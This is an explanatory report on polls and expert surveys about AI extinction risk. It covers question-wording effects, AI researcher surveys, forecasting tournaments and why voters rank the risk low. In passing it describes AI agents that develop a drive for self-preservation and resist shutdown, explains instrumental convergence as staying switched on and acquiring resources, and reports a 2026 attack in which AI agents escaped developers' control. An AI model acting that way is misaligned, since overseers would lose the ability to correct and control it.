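As in YouGov's 2026 questions about "a technology" and AI, people reacted to the threat that a question named. Before the poll mentioned any causes, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, and 83% about at least one of the nine threats. YouGov likened the result to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than the general outcome it would cause.

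### Time horizons, verbs and answer options

When a question sets no deadline, people can consider the distant future. In the redesigned poll, which set no time limit, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. That is twice the 22% Rethink Priorities found for the next fifty years, although the two pollsters also used different scales. Rethink Priorities' own figures, 9% for ten years and 22% for fifty, are easier to compare because only the deadline changed.

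People don't seem to reach these answers by adding up a yearly risk. In a July 2018 survey of 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. At a constant yearly risk, 1% over 50 years would become about 2% over 100 and just under 10% over 500. Respondents may have expected the danger to grow later this century, but they may also have chosen round numbers. Each person answered all three questions, which may have encouraged them to give clearly larger figures for the longer periods.

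The same survey asked some people to estimate the chance that humans would "go extinct" and others the chance that humans would "be wiped out". The difference between their estimates was not statistically significant. Using a synonym may not matter much if the meaning and the scale stay the same.

The way a question describes AI can matter more. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9% in a Monmouth University poll two months earlier that used the phrase "computers that can think for themselves". That phrase may have made people think of hostile machines, but Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options and had a larger sample, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

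Respondents can also infer from the answer options what a normal answer is. In a 2013 survey of 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries, the lowest option Randle and Eckersley offered was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". 24% of respondents put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey, where people typed their own number.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is a more extreme case. It asked the audience at a Harvard event to choose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 40% to 60%. The question came from an earlier survey in which AI researchers typed a figure instead, and their median was 5%. The gap cannot be attributed to the ranges alone, because the audience had chosen to attend the event, the question had an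 added qualification, and more than two years had passed since the earlier survey.

### Statements with experts behind them

Signatories lend authority to an open letter or statement, so a poll that mentions them might measure trust in experts. YouGov tested this by randomly giving respondents one of three versions of a question about the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development.

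| What the question mentioned | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side's arguments | 57% | 22% |
| More than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears | 61% | 19% |
| The leaders, plus critics who said they overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |

Only about 330 people saw each version, so chance could explain all of these differences. Mentioning technology leaders may add a few points, but it can't account for most of the support. The second version, with identical wording, had drawn 69% support in YouGov's earlier and much larger poll. That eight-point drop between polls is larger than any effect of the wording. The first poll took place soon after the letter appeared, when the news was fresher.

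Rethink Priorities asked about the same pause, telling respondents that "some" technology leaders supported it and others did not. It found 51% in favour, 25% against and 20% neutral. Some of the people who supported the pause in YouGov's poll might have chosen a neutral answer if the poll had offered one.

Rethink Priorities' June poll asked people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and whether they supported it, and almost equal shares said yes to each. The poll varied the order of the two questions and of the answers so that neither order could consistently favour one side. The wording had more effect on the other responses, with 26% disagreeing but only 22% opposing, and 12% neutral on agreement but 18% neutral on support. Majority agreement is also compatible with the most common estimate of extinction risk being about 1%, since even a 1% chance of extinction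 might deserve priority.

### Which results survive a change of format

The form of the question changes how risks compare with each other much less than it changes the estimates themselves. Nuclear war ranks above AI whether people name causes from memory, choose several from a list, choose only one, or rate their concern or the likelihood. In the odds experiment, the estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million, but AI's share of the danger stayed roughly the same. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds.

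A threat's exact rank can depend on whether people are asked about concern or likelihood. In YouGov's redesigned poll, AI came fifth of nine threats by concern but seventh by likelihood, where it fell behind asteroids. The pattern was reversed for an "act of God", which 62% thought likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about.

Large differences between groups can also persist when the question changes. Both of YouGov's April 2023 polls found that younger Americans were more concerned about extinction. In the second, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood instead of concern and also found that belief fell with age. But the pattern did not hold when the question was about priorities, and 18- to 24-year-olds were the most likely to disagree with the Center for AI Safety's statement. The age pattern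 was also absent from YouGov's 2026 survey.

No single probability passes the same test, but people may still feel sure of theirs. In the 2018 survey, the median confidence in the 50-year estimate was 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, although 49 of the 395 participants volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

The question's format could decide whether a policy looks worthwhile. In the earlier example, a country of 10 million people can spend $50 billion to halve the risk of extinction from AI. If the risk is 2%, as a sample of college graduates estimated in one format, the policy saves 100,000 lives in expectation, at $500,000 each. If it is 1 in 30 million, as the same sample estimated in the other format, the policy saves a sixth of a life in expectation, at $300 billion per life.

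## What AI researchers, forecasters and policymakers say

AI researchers and experienced forecasters disagree about the risk almost as widely as the public does. In the main surveys, median estimates range from 0.38% among superforecasters to 10% among AI researchers, and individual researchers' answers range from 0% to 100%.

### The surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. On the main question, 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline and covered existential risk, which is broader than extinction.

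The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in early January 2024 reported this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out the outcomes people would survive, and made the median of widely scattered answers sound like the view of a whole field.

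Grace and her colleagues randomly gave other respondents different versions of the question. With a limit of 100 years, the median was again 5% and the mean was 14.4%. When the question named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. Loss of control is only one way AI could end humanity, so naming it should not have raised the estimates. Researchers seem to react to a named threat much as YouGov's respondents did.

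On a separate question about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The figures in the right-hand column come from Portfolio.hu's Hungarian account of the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

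| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median, extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, same question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |
| Most optimistic if AI develops "much slower" | 5% | 9% |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only two points, which suggests a modest shift. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version, as IFLScience reported. In 2024 the share was 51% across all three versions. A few more researchers choosing 10% over 5% could have moved the median that far. A quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to the quartiles in Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

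The rows on timing give reason for caution about all these numbers. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly. Yet in both rounds, the forecast dates for these two milestones are more than fifty years apart. The 2023 researchers also put the first milestone 17 years away when asked for the year matching a given probability, but 34 years away when asked for the probability for a given year.

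Despite higher risk estimates, respondents did not agree on slowing AI development. When asked in 2024 which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A much larger share, 72%, supported more safety research.

Other dangers also worried them more. In the same round, 83% said AI spreading false information, such as deepfakes, was cause for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio.hu also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. Researchers, like the public, can give a danger a sizeable probability when asked for one, even if few of them bring it up unprompted.

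The December 2024 answers predate the incidents of July 2026, and the newest poll of researchers is small. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers who had written AI papers from October 1 to 9, 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of surveyed researchers favoured slowing or stopping it, which may be the same poll with those who wanted a complete stop included. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error on 40% would be over 9 points, so the result doesn't show that researchers have become more opposed to fast development since 2024. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would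 pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' main question in November 2026, and their median answer was 10% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Kauk warns that the models probably echo their training data, including published expert polls, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

### Who replies

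AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies. That is a response rate of 10%, counting people it had invited by mistake and later removed, compared with about 15% in 2023. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

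Among the researchers who replied in 2024, 51% gave at least a 10% chance. If the 90% who did not reply were half as likely to give that answer, the true share would be about 28%. That would still be a large minority, but it would be wrong to say that half the field sees a one-in-ten risk.

Grace and her colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The check is useful, but it can only compare traits known for everyone on the mailing list, and those don't include views on extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that critics have underrated the survey because of misunderstandings, and concedes that her group's brief description of an earlier round may have contributed to them.

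Selection can also make surveys understate researchers' concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone convinced that AI will end humanity may never go into AI research. The 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. It is hard to say which of these biases is largest, so the surveys are better evidence that serious worry is common among AI researchers than that the risk is 5% or 10%.

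### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether knowledgeable people would converge if they argued for long enough. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning before revising their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute paid prizes for accuracy and for good written arguments. Because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, it also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

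At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, which the institute defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for the experts and about 2% for the superforecasters.

The eightfold gap between the experts and the superforecasters is much smaller than the 600,000-fold drop that came with a change of response format. In the earlier example, a country of 10 million people can spend $50 billion to halve its risk of extinction. That policy costs about $330,000 per expected life saved if the experts are right, and about $2.6 million if the superforecasters are.

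Four months of debate barely narrowed the gap, partly because the two groups started from different kinds of evidence. Many superforecasters started from history, in which predictions of doom have failed and large disasters have left survivors. The worried experts started from an argument about how people could lose control of AI. Each group could listen to the other's case and still think it rested on the wrong kind of evidence. No event due within a few months could settle the disagreement, and some participants made little effort to persuade anyone.

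The institute then tried again with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, chosen because they disagreed. In the project, published in 2024, they spent eight weeks on the question. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main reason they still disagreed, and learning the outcome of even the most informative events participants could identify before 2030 would have closed only a small part of the gap.

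The two sides' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were surprisingly close. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction or some other very bad outcome for humanity at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. So much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become powerful enough to do such damage, and whether people would have time to adapt.

People without settled views are easier to persuade. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a speaker who thinks the danger is extreme led about an hour of argument and questions. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups are tiny and people may have wanted to please the speaker, but the pattern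 fits what happened in the tournament.

By 2025 some of the tournament's short-run questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median forecast for when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is evidence against the superforecasters' judgment of timing, which was an important reason for their low estimates of extinction risk. But participants who did better on the short-run questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of that risk, so the results don't show which group is right about it.

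The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and the public for forecasts. The same review of forecasting methods reports that the panel's median expert expects AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century", though Portfolio.hu notes that this expert foresees much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. In late spring 2026 the institute also asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that would kill at least 10% of the world's people. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article on the project says AI will "probably not" kill us all, but calls the chances worryingly high.

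### What divides the experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people could switch off if something went wrong. Others expected advanced systems to act as agents and develop a drive for self-preservation.

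Academics and AI safety researchers differed sharply on whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. Safety researchers also tended to agree that existing methods could lead to AI that beats the best human scientists, but only 27% of all respondents did.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the concern. One of these is instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Field's table, 63% had never come across the term or had only heard of it. (His abstract gives a figure for the same concept that doesn't fit the table.)

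Field concludes that explaining these ideas better should come first. That may be right, but the correlation doesn't show that learning about safety makes people worried. People who are already worried have more reason to read the literature, and some go into safety research. Safety researchers were only about 9% of the sample, or around ten people, and most of them came from the fellowship programme Field belonged to. Some sceptics may also never have learned the vocabulary because they found the basic premise implausible.

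The two sides share a lot despite falling into separate clusters. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 1% can think it deserves researchers' concern and also think that people who put it at 50% are overstating it.

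### Severe harm within five years

Most of these surveys cover the coming decades, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about the five years to late 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated each of 24 risks from negligible to catastrophic.

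The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. They gave competition between developers 16.6%. They expected practical safety measures to lower the figures, but still put five risks above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and unemployment and inequality.

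These numbers look far more alarming than the tournament's, mainly because "catastrophic" meant something much milder. It included more than a million deaths, which is close to one year's road deaths worldwide, a financial loss of over $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, or severe damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. An expert could expect a $100 billion cyberattack by 2030 and still put the chance of extinction at zero. The risks also overlap, so adding up the percentages would count some disasters several times. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

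The study is most useful for ranking dangers, and for showing that experts who fear AI-made weapons or the concentration of power don't see those as problems for the distant future. It contains very little about extinction. Its introduction cites the experts' estimate of roughly 3% from the tournament but omits the superforecasters' much lower one.

### Experts compared with voters

Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) asked AI experts and registered US voters about the same 18 risks, from biased systems and misinformation to the collapse of civilisation. The study offers the best comparison of the two groups, because separate polls of experts and the public usually differ in wording. Voters judged the risks more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and they wanted slower AI development. The two groups agreed more on who should be in charge, and both preferred international oversight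 to leaving AI to national governments or companies.

Surveys of general attitudes toward AI have found similar results. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio.hu cites, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Experts may see benefits that others miss, or they may view AI more favorably because their income depends on it.

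Voters are more worried even though they tend to expect less progress than experts do. On the institute's standing panel, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. Many people seem to fear AI because they doubt that companies or governments will handle it well, and they can have that fear without expecting AI to become very capable.

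The comparison is less clear for extinction itself. Rethink Priorities found a public median of 15%, higher than the AI researchers' 5% from the same year, even though the researchers' question covered a wider set of outcomes. But the college graduates in the tournament's companion survey gave 2%, lower than the AI experts' 3%.

### Officials, economists and business leaders

Policymakers' views on AI extinction risk are the least well documented. No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of national legislators or senior officials how likely AI is to cause extinction. There also seems to be no such survey of economists, even though they build the models that weigh this risk against growth. A seven-country experiment on AI policy did include elite respondents, but it studied their choices between policies. Claims about what policymakers think therefore rest on speeches,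 interviews and votes, all of which politicians tailor to an audience.

At a Yale summit in June 2023, 42% of 119 chief executives said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years, CNN reported. This is weak evidence of how likely they thought that outcome was, because people can agree that AI has the potential to do something they consider unlikely. The YouGov question that offered "realistic" as an answer has a similar problem. The summit was also invitation-only and took place a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, when the subject was in the news.

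### Declarations from inside the industry

The most quoted estimates of 2026 come from individuals. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortens the period to "this decade", which would leave about four years.

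Hubinger's estimate implies a risk of at least 1% a year. That is about 20 times the risk implied by the AI Impacts median of 5% over 100 years, or about 0.05% a year, even though the median also includes outcomes that people survive.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other statements from the same weeks. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to step in could accept his reasoning and still think the overall risk is far lower.

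Executives and well-known scientists have also estimated the probability of "doom" from AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 10–30% for Elon Musk, 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI long sceptical of the danger. According to the same work, people in such lists mean different things by "doom".

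Averaging these figures wouldn't show what any population thinks, because people who consider the risk negligible have little reason to announce a number, and journalists have little reason to print it. The speakers also have conflicting interests. An executive who talks about extinction may make his product sound powerful or help bring in rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but he may also frighten customers and investors. Employees often own shares in the company they criticise, so a public warning can cost them money, which is some evidence that they are sincere, though not that they are right.

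AI company staff signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. Their signatures show that they were willing to be named in support of the text, and a long list of signatures from inside the industry carries political weight. But the letter doesn't record how many of their colleagues read it and declined to sign, or how likely each signatory thought extinction was.

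## Why belief in the risk rarely becomes a priority

Very few voters who think AI will probably wipe out humanity put it near the top of their political concerns. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. According to Jain, its director of political data, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

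That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among voters who did not think it likely, the share was between 5% and 6%. These rounded shares are too imprecise to tell apart, so believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made little difference to how people ranked it. Many of those who ranked it highly may have been thinking about jobs or data centers.

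Jain's headline goes too far in describing the 25% as not caring, because someone can care about ten issues and still have to leave out eight. AI looks much more important when voters rate it on its own. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% consider it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for regulation and job protection. These voters did not have to weigh the plan against other concerns, such as the price of groceries.

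### Rankings before and after the summer of 2026

At first, almost no voters saw AI as a top political issue. In September 2025, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked people to name the most important political issue in their own words, and the share who named technology rounded to 0%. Echelon Insights' *October 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025) lists 15 issues that voters could choose from, and AI is not among them.

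Echelon Insights had added AI as an answer option by the following summer, and 4% of voters in its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) chose it as the biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country, close to The Argument's 6%. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% also chose AI, compared with 45% for the cost of living, 30% for political corruption and 6% for the environment and climate change.

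AI's rise as a public priority can look dramatic because it started so low. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people online in January and found that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, but still ranked 29th of 39. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* emphasised that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion.

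The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 came less than four months after the attack on Hugging Face and weeks after the September warnings from AI company staff. Neither the attack nor the warnings seem to have made AI a leading issue. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which leaves at most three in ten for all other issues combined. AI may have gained a few points since July, but a change that small can't be detected from the election polls because they used different questions.

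AI did matter in the campaign because of data centers. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one in their community. Candidates such as Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, campaigned on the subject. But a voter can call several issues major factors, and most Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted Republican. Earlier CBS polling traced the opposition to worries about the environment and local resources, so the opposition is weak evidence of concern about extinction.

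### Why believers rank other issues higher

People who have never thought about AI extinction may choose "likely" only because a pollster asked, and soon forget about it. Rethink Priorities worried in 2023 that it might be recording such "pseudo-opinions". In its April poll that year, 72% of adults said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life, and fewer than 10% said they worried a lot. The researchers had no comparable figure for other issues, so it is hard to say how unusual 72% is.

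But these beliefs do seem somewhat connected to people's other views. In the same poll, respondents who thought extinction more likely were more likely to support a pause on AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that people who knew more about current AI recognised the risks of advanced AI more readily and were more likely to want strong regulation, which suggests that the fear doesn't come only from ignorance. The institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it has a stake in that finding.

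Some people may also say "likely" to express a feeling, such as anger at technology companies, without expecting everyone to die. Survey researchers call this expressive answering. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Researchers can test for expressive answering on factual questions by offering money for correct answers and seeing whether people's answers change. They can't do that for extinction, and distrust alone doesn't show that anyone's answer was insincere.

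There is more evidence that people put nearer worries ahead of extinction. Echelon asks for the biggest issue facing the country "today", so someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2060 could honestly name high rents instead. Even when people think about AI, they put other harms first. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Rethink Priorities' data, expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted daily worry better than expecting extinction did. That may be because expecting more harm than good could cover almost any complaint about AI.

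Voters may also feel that they can do nothing about the danger. Rethink Priorities suggested that people dwell more on job loss because they can prepare for it. People in the five-country survey tended to see AI as something that happens to them. They may not see a way to act through politics either, since 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy in a July 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026). Someone who sees no difference between the candidates on AI has little reason to rank it as a voting issue, however frightened she is. However, none of these surveys tested whether people who feel powerless rank AI lower.

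Voters may give low priority to threats to human survival in general. People consistently rank nuclear war above AI as a cause of extinction, but only 9% of voters in Echelon's July 2026 poll put national security among their top two issues. National security covers more than nuclear war, but the poll result suggests that AI's low priority doesn't need an explanation specific to AI.

Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares it with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would make people treat AI as a priority. The Hugging Face attack was only a partial test of this idea, because AI agents escaped their developers'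 control but most voters lost nothing as a result.

### The Seismic Foundation's message test

If extinction is too remote to motivate people, campaigners might do better with another subject. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI risk. On October 20 and 21, 2025, he and his colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans recruited through online panels. They wrote three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

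Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly. A message does well if people pick it as the most motivating more often than as the least motivating.

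Messages about jobs had the highest average score and those about existential risk the lowest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

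Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Such weapons could kill millions, so the severity of the danger doesn't seem to be what put people off. People may find these weapons easier to imagine than an AI takeover because they have seen pictures of Hiroshima.

Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can distort the result. One mental-health message, in which someone says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which was about zero without it. Better-written messages about extinction might also have done better. The test took place nine months before the Hugging Face attack, which gave campaigners a real event to point to.

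The method can't show whether any of the messages would work. One theme would come last whether all 18 messages led people to protest or none did. Respondents only said which message would move them, and the researchers did not check whether anyone signed or wrote anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and seldom connected the problem with political action. So even the winning theme may not lead worried people to vote on the issue.

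### The headline experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used three online experiments to test what people think after reading about extinction. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 people from the United Kingdom in the second study. Some participants, chosen at random, read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

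Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. Capability is rated from 1 to 5, and likelihood and impact are rated from 1 to 10.

| What participants rated | Change in Study 1 or 2 | Change in Study 3 |
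|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm | −0.42 (Study 2), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they applied a correction, which the labels in the table reflect. The existential headlines reliably raised belief that AI could cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The increase on a ten-point question about capability was not significant after the correction.

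The drop of 0.42 is the only result that suggests distraction. It just missed statistical significance, and it disappeared in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants compared with 3,000 in Study 2. A small effect is still possible, but the evidence as a whole doesn't support one.

In Study 3, participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact, even though the death of everyone should far outweigh biased hiring software. This may be because many people don't take extinction literally when they answer, but a scale that stops at 10 also leaves little room to show the difference.

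Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with Seismic's because the two groups measured different things. Suppose a woman rates AI's ability to end humanity at 2 out of 5 and its ability to destroy jobs at 4. After reading about extinction, she raises the first rating to 3 and leaves the second at 4. Her change would add to the effect that Hoes and Gilardi found, but if Seismic then asked which message would make her call her senator, she could still choose the one about jobs.

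Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, and so tend to dismiss messages about extinction. The headline experiments raise a problem for this explanation, because Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not dismiss such messages, at least not straight away. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Underestimating growth might explain why someone doubts that AI will become dangerous soon, but not why 25% of voters consider extinction likely and still rank other issues higher. The lack of a personal connection fits those voters better. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these mechanisms for AI.

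### The Harvard event

A speaker at a live event can make a longer argument than fits in a headline. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, was the subject of a public event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, followed by 13 minutes of audience questions.

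Kestin and Soares report their survey of the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. These respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

That increase looks larger than it was because the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring answer ranges. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants chose the same range both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

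The newcomers raised their estimates most, by an average of 12 points, compared with three points among those who had heard a great deal about the subject. They also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. No later survey measured whether either change lasted.

The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares note that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024, as did 70% of American voters in 2023. After the event, 96% of the audience agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%.

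The speaker also had an interest in the result, because he was promoting a book and helped write the study. The survey's anonymity would have reduced any pressure to please him, but not removed it. The event had no control group, so some or all of the change in belief may have come from answering the same questions twice rather than from the argument. Nobody asked the audience to rank AI against inflation or healthcare, so even a lasting change of belief might not have altered their political priorities.

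### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a defence of taking existential risk seriously, quotes them as calling such fearmongering "not constructive". The headline experiments are good evidence against that view if the editors meant that readers would lose interest in bias or misinformation. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and argues that one worry about AI usually comes with others. In Study 1 people became more worried about both kinds of harm, but Study 3 only weakly supports that result.

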